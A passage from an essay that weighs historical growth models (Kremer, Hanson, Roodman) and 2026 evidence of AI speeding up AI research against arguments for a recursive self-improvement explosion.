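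Karpathy replied that computers had been doing human labor for decades without changing the curve of economic growth. He was also suspicious of economic records from before the Industrial Revolution, though he said he had no strong opinion about them.

The records are poor, but arithmetic shows that growth must once have been much slower. An economy that grows by 2% a year for a thousand years becomes 400 million times as large. The world had about 600 million people in 1700, so if growth had been 2% a year since 700, the economy of 700 could have supported only one or two people at 1700 living standards.

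In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Karpathy wants both an explosion and constant 2% growth. The complaint is fair under the strict definition of an explosion. But Karpathy can drop the word, which he uses much as Tyler does, and still forecast 2% growth. To judge that forecast, we need to know why growth once accelerated and why the acceleration stopped.

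### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration with a feedback loop in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The loop has two steps:

1. **People have ideas.** Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, however many others are using it.
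2. **Ideas feed people.** For most of history, better farming led to larger populations rather than richer ones. When there was more food, the population grew until income per person was back near its old level.

If N is the number of people and g is how inventive each person is, the first step gives

growth rate of technology = g × N

The second step depends on how much output rises when more people work the same land. Kremer suggests that 1% more workers might produce about 0.67% more, which leaves each of them about 0.33% poorer. A 1% improvement in technology can therefore support about 3% more people before income falls back to where it was, so

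growth rate of population = 3 × g × N

The percentage growth rate is proportional to the population, so the exponent is 2 in the notation used earlier for growth equations. An exponent of 1 would give exponential growth.

Kremer compared this rule with estimates of world population going back a million years. The annual growth rate of the population rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people.

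| Year | World population | Growth predicted by the rule, per year | Growth in Kremer's data, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.002% | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1650 | 545 million | 0.27% | 0.23% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.45% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 2.2% | 1.8% |

By this rule, a population of one billion takes 100 years to reach two billion, 50 more to reach four and 25 more to reach eight. The infinitely many later doublings would all fit into another 25 years. The real population took about 110 years to go from one billion to two, about 45 more to reach four and nearly 50 more to reach eight.

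The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had extended a similar curve in 1960 and announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population is now a little over eight billion.

### Regions cut off by the sea

The table can't show that population caused the acceleration, because technology might have sped up for some other reason and population grown as a result. Kremer therefore looked for separate regions that began with similar technology but different numbers of people.

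Around 10,000 BC, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world. These regions then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If they started with about the same population density, those with more land had more people, and Kremer's model predicts that they would have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km², about 1500 |
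|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | About 0.001 | 0 |

Kremer's ranking of the regions by technology matches their ranking by land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania's few thousand people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea rose. If land area made no difference, the chance of all five regions ranking in this order would be 1 in 120.

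Kremer's model fits the order of the regions better than it fits the numbers. When he sets it to match the population density of Europe, Asia and Africa, it predicts about a sixth of the density that the Americas had. The model also requires population to affect growth about six times as strongly as it does in the world figures. And a large continent has advantages besides more inventors, such as more wild plants and animals to domesticate. The comparison is still good evidence that a tiny population can stagnate or even go backwards, but five regions are too few to establish Kremer's equation.

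### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson sees a series of steps where Kremer sees a smooth curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, divides two million years of economic history into three modes, each with its own steady rate of growth:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
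| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

A new mode of growth starts as a small part of the old economy and outgrows the rest. Suppose 99% of an economy grows by 0.1% a year and the other 1% grows by 3%. The whole economy then grows by 0.13% a year. After about 160 years the two parts are equally large and the whole grows by 1.55% a year, although neither part has sped up. A change of mode can therefore raise the growth rate twelvefold without a feedback loop in which growth speeds up further growth.

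Farming and industry each doubled output more than a hundred times as fast as the previous mode of growth. Hanson calculates that if the next change is similar, the economy will double about every two weeks, and that the change could come within a century. But the forecast depends heavily on how he combines the modes. A version that adds four modes together gives a next doubling time of from about two and a half weeks to four years.

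Hanson's preferred version has also done poorly so far. It implied that growth would keep accelerating towards a doubling of the economy every 6.3 years. In 2000 Hanson put the current doubling time at roughly 15 years, but the next doubling took 19. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he still expected a new growth mode within a century or so, with the economy doubling every month or faster, but conceded that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

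### Roodman's fit

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, tested how well one curve could describe the whole record. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and assumed that

growth rate = s × (output)^B

where s is a constant, with adjustments for depreciation and for random shocks such as plagues and wars. With B = 0, growth is exponential, and B = 1 is Kremer's simple rule applied to output. Roodman's best estimate is 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast.

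The shocks matter because their effects last. A plague leaves fewer people to invent things, so the economy starts the next century smaller and grows more slowly. Roodman's less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, shows 20 histories simulated with the model. One takes off by 3000 BC, while others still haven't by AD 5000.

If B stays above zero, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date is 2047, give or take 16 years. He doesn't expect output to become infinite, because energy and natural resources are limited. In one of his simulations, output shoots up, then falls to zero as growth uses up those resources. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than its last two centuries suggest, and could either boom or collapse.

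The exact year deserves little weight, because it changes with the data used. When Roodman fitted the model to data ending in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047. With a different set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022.

Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the paths the model predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicted. So the Industrial Revolution was too sudden to fit a smooth curve, even one with random shocks, and recent growth has been too steady to fit it.

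### Doubts about the ancient data

All these curves are based on guesses for the years before about 1500. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth had been speeding up all along, and he thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the data at least as well.

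Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a long comment that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, and Kremer's table shows why. In the table, population grew 2.5-fold in those 1,500 years. That pace would give about 450-fold growth over 10,000 years, but population grew only 42-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, so growth seems to have sped up. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million instead of 170 million, a 50% difference, then it grew 64-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1 and 1.7-fold in the 1,500 years after. The later pace would give only 30-fold growth over 10,000 years, so growth would seem to have slowed down.

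Christiano still preferred the smooth curve. He argued that it needs fewer assumptions than three periods with separate growth rates, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answered that even those data are rough, and that potatoes and corn spread from the Americas to the rest of the world at the start of that period, a one-time gain. He also thought that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grow in fundamentally different ways. Farmers can build up herds and cleared land, which foragers mostly can't because they move around, and industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organized research.

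Garfinkel fitted population data up to 1700 and estimated the exponent that Roodman calls B at between −0.2 and 0.5. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, when any value above zero leads to ever-faster growth. Garfinkel's range doesn't show whether B is above zero, since it runs from a value that implies slightly slowing growth to one almost as high as Roodman's own estimate. Roodman was also open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and thought there was a significant chance that all of them are over.

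None of them doubts that growth rose a great deal in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. It is still unknown whether that rise continued an older trend, and better statistical methods can't make up for the lack of population counts from earlier periods.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's full model includes a reason for the acceleration to end. Populations can grow only so fast, because people need many years to have and raise children. While technology improved slowly, population growth could keep pace and use up the gains. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person began to rise, and people with higher incomes eventually had fewer children. Kremer mentions several likely reasons, including that when wages are higher, parents, especially women, give up more income for the time they spend raising children.

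Demographers call this change the demographic transition. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. The second step of the loop had stopped working, because more output no longer led to more people.

To see what that does to growth, Kremer used a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones, later a co-author of the study that found ideas getting harder to find. With A for the level of technology and the values Kremer derives,

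growth rate of technology = g × N^1.2 / A^0.6

More people speed up progress, but each advance makes the next one harder. The result depends on what happens to the population:

| Population | Growth rate of technology |
|---|---|
| Rises with food supply, as in Kremer's simple model | Becomes eight times as high each time technology doubles |
| Grows by 1% a year, whatever happens to output | Settles at 2% a year |
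| Stays constant | Falls by about a third each time technology doubles |

In the first row, doubling the technology supports eight times as many people, which far outweighs the extra difficulty. In the second row, the growing population just offsets that difficulty.

So one equation can account for both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Tom Davidson uses this kind of reasoning in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that such models are consistent with growth not having risen since 1880, but that they allow it to accelerate again if extra output produces extra people.

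The explanation does not fully account for growth in the United States. Population growth there fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, which by the equation should eventually have slowed technology too. Yet income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman points out that standard economic models produce steady growth only because economists build it into them.

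Research spending probably fills part of the gap. Since the 1930s, American research effort has grown far faster than the population, as companies and governments put a growing share of their resources into research. That share can't rise forever. Steady growth may therefore be a temporary balance between harder problems and more researchers, which is a reason not to treat 2% growth as a law.

### What the longer record does to the argument from precedent

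The argument from precedent is that civilization has improved itself for a very long time without exploding. That is true of the richest countries since 1820, but much more doubtful for the whole period since 10,000 BC. By 1960, population had doubled between nine and ten times and was growing more than 400 times as fast as at the start. If Kremer is right about the cause, this was an explosion in the strict sense. Growth still jumped if Garfinkel is right, though for reasons that may never recur.

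World population grew to over 200 times its size between 10,000 BC and 1800, but as far as anyone knows, people were not born any more capable. If Kremer is right, farming turned its output into more people, who made further improvements, and growth sped up for as long as this continued. Compilers, chips and machine tools also made people more productive, but none of them could directly turn its output into more people to make improvements.

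AI could make this possible again. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of its AI, and it has no reason to want fewer copies as it gets richer. In a conversation with Karpathy, Patel similarly argued that growing populations drove much of past economic growth, that populations in the leading countries have stopped growing much, and that AI would bring back the growth in numbers.

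Skeptics can answer that the acceleration was extremely slow. In Kremer's data, population growth took about eighteen centuries to rise from 0.06% a year to 0.6%. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth in income per person took the whole nineteenth century to rise from 0.5% a year to 2%. Since then, growth has stayed steady through the arrival of electricity, cars, computers and the internet, even though people expected great things of those too.

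The slowness is weak evidence about AI, because it came partly from how long people take to grow up. The steady growth is better evidence, but it comes from a period in which inventions helped people without adding to their number. Kremer's and Jones's equations predict steady growth in that period, but we can't tell from them whether AI will count as more people or as one more invention.

Karpathy, who has doubts about what AI can do, guessed that only 10 to 20% of the economy is work that someone could do from home on a computer. By Amdahl's formula, making 20% of all work instant would raise output by only a quarter. Mowshowitz put knowledge work at around 75% of economic value, which would allow output to quadruple, but he based that figure on rough shares from an AI model and split mixed jobs evenly between knowledge work and other work. Both results are one-time gains, and neither includes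 anything the AIs might invent.

The extra people in Kremer's loop could also do every job the loop required. They cleared land, grew food, built workshops and raised the next generation of inventors. Copies of an AI model need chips and electricity, and people still do much of the work of supplying both.

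## AI systems that help build AI systems

Building an AI model also takes people, but of all the loops in which people use tools to make better tools, this is the one where the human share of the work is visibly shrinking every year. Until about 2023, programmers at AI companies wrote their code by hand. Chatbots then began to write short pieces of it. By 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, were writing and running code for hours and handing parts of the job to other agents.

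Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how one leading company divides the work:

| Step | Who does it at Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Mostly people |
| Designing experiments | People and AI, or AI alone if someone has fixed the goal and the way to score it |
| Writing the code | Mostly AI, with people directing it |
| Running the experiments | Mostly AI |
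| Judging the results | Mostly people, who decide which results to trust |
| Reviewing changes to the code | AI first, then people |

The figures used here end in May 2026. Models have improved since then, so the human share is probably smaller now, at the end of the year.

### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality or usefulness.

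In March 2026 the company also asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By Amdahl's law, that would be consistent with people still doing about a quarter of the work if AI did the rest instantly. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

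Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, applies similar reasoning to the amount of code engineers produce. If coding takes up half of an engineer's time and each line needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and testing, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. For an eightfold increase, coding would have to take up seven-eighths of the engineer's time to begin with.

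More likely, engineers now use code for things they used to leave undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they can't have been worth four years of an engineer's best work, or someone would have started on them sooner.

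More activity doesn't always lead to more finished work. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with AI, now produce far more ideas, initiatives and tools than the company can pursue.

Anthropic reports that human review of all the new code has become a bottleneck, as Chollet would expect. The company now has Claude check every proposed change before it goes in. When Anthropic tried this on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That would have helped, but people would still have had to find the rest.

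### Measuring the speedup

Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for an experiment. In a survey by METR (2026), people thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the measure, and made them 3 times as fast. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier studies, which showed how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work.

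In the best-known of those studies, run between February and June 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on some tasks and not on others, and they took about 20% longer with it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second attempt, with newer tools, that August. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and lower pay put off others. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

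METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits needed 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. These results are weak evidence because the developers who gained the most probably stayed away, so the true speedup could have been much larger.

METR's latest attempt, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In this small pilot from November, participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

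Both models came out in 2026, so this is a large improvement in a short time. The comparison doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. Making a program run faster is also the kind of task that suits AI best.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what the code does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

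Anthropic cautions against reading 52 as a speedup of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more reliable because every model and person starts from the same code.

AlphaEvolve, the program that trimmed a circuit in Google's chips, shows how much smaller the gains can be when experts have already done their best. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to break up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made one operation 23% faster but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which suggests that the operation took up about a twentieth of that time.

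AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a small closed loop, and the numbers are good enough to estimate its gain, k:

1. AlphaEvolve cuts training time by 1%.
2. Google spends the time it saved on training the next Gemini for about 1% longer.
3. Assume, generously, that 1% more training lets the next AlphaEvolve find savings that are 1% larger. It then saves 1.01% instead of 1%.
4. The first saving of 1% has therefore led to a further saving of 0.01%, so k = 0.01 / 1 = 0.01.

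If the loop went on forever, the total saving would be 1% / (1 − 0.01), or about 1.0101%. To reach a gain of 1, the extra 1% of training would have to double what the next AlphaEvolve can find. Even the self-optimizing compiler had a gain of 0.2, twenty times this loop's 0.01.

A single saving understates what AI does for Google. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which freed up 0.7% of the company's computing power on average, and it cut the time engineers needed to tune an operation from months to days. About seventy separate savings of 1% would halve the training time. Under the same generous assumption, a loop that achieved this with every new model would have a gain of about 1.

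In both cases, somebody had chosen the goal and a computer could measure success in seconds or hours. Anthropic gave agents a more open problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were expected to fall between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after learning from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power.

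The agents came up with their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also worked less well on Anthropic's full-size models, so a very high score on a small test doesn't guarantee that a method will be much use for building the next Claude.

### Tests of research judgment

If AI can carry out nearly any experiment, how much humans contribute to the research depends mostly on who decides which experiments are worth doing. Researchers call skill at making this choice "research taste".

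Anthropic used real work sessions from early 2026 to test how well AI models choose the next step in research. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 51% of the time and the one from Mythos Preview (April 2026) 64% of the time.

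But these were all moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in four is poor, which is only a guess, a model that wins 64% of those and 20% of the rest would beat the researcher about 31% of the time overall. The test is good evidence that models are improving, but it suggests that in early 2026 they would still have been a poor replacement for the researchers they were helping.

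Later models have done much better on a different kind of test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, such as choosing good training data. Each model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI program wrote and ran the code. Everyone used the same program, so better programming couldn't give anyone an advantage. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip.

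The measure compares how much computing time a model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model gets a 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282, against $9,123 for the experts. The best models' results on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

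The same tests can also be scored by how good the final result was, ignoring the time it took. Performance on that measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign of acceleration. Both results can be right, because if scores rise only slowly after the first few hours, a slightly better researcher will reach an old score much sooner without getting far beyond it. The first measure is relevant to how fast AI research could go, and the second to how far.

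Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the solutions. None contained a component that didn't already exist in published research. The human experts' solutions didn't either, so the result doesn't show that AI can't invent anything. About 72% of the experts' solutions combined known methods, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed a known method in some way. Forty hours of computing on a well-defined problem may be unlikely to produce inventions.

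### Why the tests disagree

Results were much less impressive in *TASTE*, where Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, did about as well as guessing.

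An AI model can apparently design experiments better than an expert and still be hardly better than chance at judging research proposals. One reason is that a model in TasteVal runs an experiment, sees the score and tries again, whereas a model in TASTE has to judge an idea that nobody has tried. Jaffe and Sherburn have some evidence that the feedback matters. When they hid the scoring method for four of their problems, the result for one model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with could still see their scores.

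The standard of success is also different, because TasteVal has a measured result and TASTE has only the researchers' opinions. Those researchers agreed with one another just 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by letting them talk, then keeping only the cases in which they were confident and scored the proposals far apart. When a model disagrees with the researchers, its answer may reflect worse judgment or something they missed, and only carrying out the research would show which.

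TASTE is also small, with 92 pairs, so each model's score could easily be off by 10 percentage points. Even Fable 5's 60% is not far from random guessing, and the order of the models is not very reliable.

Still, other tests also suggest that models are weakest at choosing the question:

- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.
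- *rTaste* (2026) covers small experiments that models proposed after reading a recent paper. Most were sound, but few opened up a new direction.
- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, asked models to write proposals using only papers published up to 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models did well at guessing the broad directions and much worse at the specific methods.

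The last of these could just mean that the models had good ideas of a different kind. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to rate proposals and papers that hadn't matched anything, without telling them which came from AI. The experts thought the AI's ideas were less feasible and less likely to succeed.

Anthropic argues that major new ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at that. This seems right, and it means that AI could speed up research a great deal without good judgment about which directions to pursue. But people would then still have to choose them, so the human share of the work would stop shrinking before it reached zero.

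### Has AI progress itself sped up?

All of this matters to the argument about explosions mainly if AI is improving faster than before, and by one common measure it is. The measure is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a person. Anthropic notes that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

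The examples it gives are less convincing. Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Sonnet 3.7 could manage tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 could manage tasks of 12 hours. Task length doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second, which on its own would be a slowdown. The overall trend is better evidence because it uses many more models, but the choice of models clearly affects the apparent rate of growth.

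This measure is also becoming less useful, because the best models can now do nearly all the tasks METR has for testing them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are getting harder to measure.

The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at the company's own data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they relied mainly on an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8.

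Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The index also has no natural unit, like Elo points in chess, so "1.9 times as fast" means only that models gained 1.9 times as many points a year. It mostly covers tasks with clear right answers, at which AI has improved the most. The pace has probably risen, but possibly by much less than a factor of two.

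Faster progress isn't necessarily due to AI helping to build AI, because AI companies have also been spending more and more on chips. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI's help with research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

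If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2. Progress would then have been about 1.6 times as fast with AI as without it. With the lower figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3. The next table compares these estimates with the earlier ones, though only roughly, because the periods differ.

| Measure | How many times as much or as fast |
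|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 |
| Output, as Anthropic's researchers estimated it | About 4 |
| Progress of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Progress of all companies' models | 1.4 |
| The part of that progress due to AI's help | About 1.3 to 1.6 |

The numbers are smaller for measures closer to what matters for the loop. Some of the extra code goes into unimportant work, some of it waits for review, and experiments need chips, whose supply doesn't grow when code is ready sooner. Even so, 1.3 to 1.6 is a large effect for a tool to have on building its successor. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving would hardly show up in a measure like this.

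Revenue adds to this feedback loop because better models earn more, and companies spend much of what they earn on chips for the next ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026.

Some of this apparent acceleration comes from adding two companies together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total would have grown faster even if neither company's growth had sped up, as happens in Hanson's model when a new mode of growth overtakes an old one. The spending this revenue funds still accounts for a large part of AI's progress, including much of the pace that AI's help then multiplied.

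Outsiders can check little of the evidence for the loop itself. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. Anthropic seems to take the conclusion seriously. It has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI helped much and AI is plausibly the cause. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company told investors that it might be about to meet this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

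Even a real doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain rather than an explosion in the strict sense. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. But METR had only about a year of faster progress to judge from, which is too short to show what kind of growth it is. If the pace rises again in 2027 without a matching jump in spending on chips, a one-time gain will be a much less plausible explanation.

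## Whether improving a mind differs from improving its tools

Proponents of an intelligence explosion can accept the history of compilers, chips and companies and still say that it tells us little about AI. They argue that in each of those loops, people improved the things they think and work with, while their brains stayed the same. In a 2012 passage that Vinding quotes, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the institute that later became MIRI, wrote that when a machine intelligence improves itself, it improves "the intelligence that does the improving".

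Yudkowsky gave a longer version in a 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

### The protected level

Over billions of years, natural selection turned single cells into cats. Each new adaptation made others possible, but adaptations rarely changed the process that produced them, mutation followed by survival of the fittest. Yudkowsky calls such an unchanging part a protected level. The few exceptions include sex, which let natural selection combine useful genes from two parents. Yudkowsky thinks these rare changes mark the great epochs in the history of life.

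Culture and technology also have a protected level, the human brain. People invented farming, writing and science, and each discovery helped with later ones, but their brains stayed much the same throughout. Science teaches people to think better, though Yudkowsky considers its effect on the brain shallow. Whoever first worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to follow it. Scientific advice also works only on a brain that can already use it, so telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment would achieve nothing.

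An AI might have no protected level. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better method for storing and retrieving memories. The task looks as ordinary as writing a chess program, but if the AI uses the old method for its own memory, it can switch to the new one and start on the next problem with a better memory.

### The tree of causes

Yudkowsky pictures the causes of progress as a tree with five levels. The root is at the top of this table, and the changes listed are only examples.

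| Level | What it contains | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| What designs the mind | For people, natural selection | Sexual reproduction |
| How the mind works | The brain's ways of learning, remembering and reasoning | A better memory |
| Knowledge of how to find things out | Scientific method | Controlled experiments |
| Knowledge | How gravity works, how much weight steel can bear | A stronger steel |
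| Particular problems | Building a bridge | A lighter bridge |

A change at one level affects every level below it. A stronger steel helps people build bridges and ships. Controlled experiments help them find stronger steels, better drugs and better crops. A better memory would help with all of that. People have made many changes at the lower three levels and very few at the upper two.

Yudkowsky had made the same point two years earlier in an email, *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006): "The further down you reach, the more power." (By "down" he meant towards the machinery of thought, which is up in this table.) His example was that nobody can speed up their neurons from 200 cycles a second to 200 million by thinking about it. He called this a "cheap shot" but a valid one, since the brain's methods of thinking may have as much room for improvement as its hardware.

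### Fizzle or run away

The claim in "Recursive Self-Improvement" that such a loop should either flatline or take off rests on two historical observations. One is that natural selection, though it searched blindly, kept producing better brains without slowing down. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, and a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. The other is that human brains then produced exponential or slightly faster progress while hardly changing themselves.

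Yudkowsky asked what would happen if those results could also improve the brain. He argued that a weak improver would soon run out of changes it could make, as EURISKO did, while a strong one would speed up enormously. Progress at a human pace would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, and he called the range of rates that would work "extremely narrow".

The width of the gap can be worked out from r, the returns to research effort. If E is all the effort ever spent, capability is proportional to E^r. With a fixed improver, the same effort goes in every year. If the technology itself does all the research, each year's effort is proportional to its capability, so

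dE/dt = c × E^r

where c is a constant. The next table shows how much capability grows each time the total time since the start doubles, once the process is well under way.

| r | Improver stays fixed | Improver improves too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, as for the whole US economy | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.75 | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.9 | 1.9-fold | 512-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | Steady exponential growth |
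| 5, as for chips | 32-fold | Infinite at a finite date, on paper |

The top row is close to a fizzle and the bottom row shows runaway growth, but many outcomes lie between them. With r at 0.9, capability would double nine times between the tenth year and the twentieth, then take another twenty years to double nine more times. Growth would be fast but would gradually slow down. So Yudkowsky needs evidence that r is far from this middle range.

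Yudkowsky's evidence was that constant brains had produced exponential progress. But only the brain's design was constant, while the number of brains rose enormously. American research effort alone has grown 23-fold since the 1930s. Yudkowsky mentioned that larger numbers may have helped, but he didn't subtract their effect. For AI software, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds some evidence of increasing returns, which would put r above 1, but describes it as highly uncertain and calls for experiments to settle the matter. Both a runaway and an intermediate outcome therefore remain possible.

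A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that negative feedback might also hold the process back. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns. Those he could think of, such as growing bureaucracies, came from human stupidity and conflicting interests, which he thought an AI would not have. Limited computing power is another candidate, since AIs doing research need the same chips as their experiments.

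### Why only minds?

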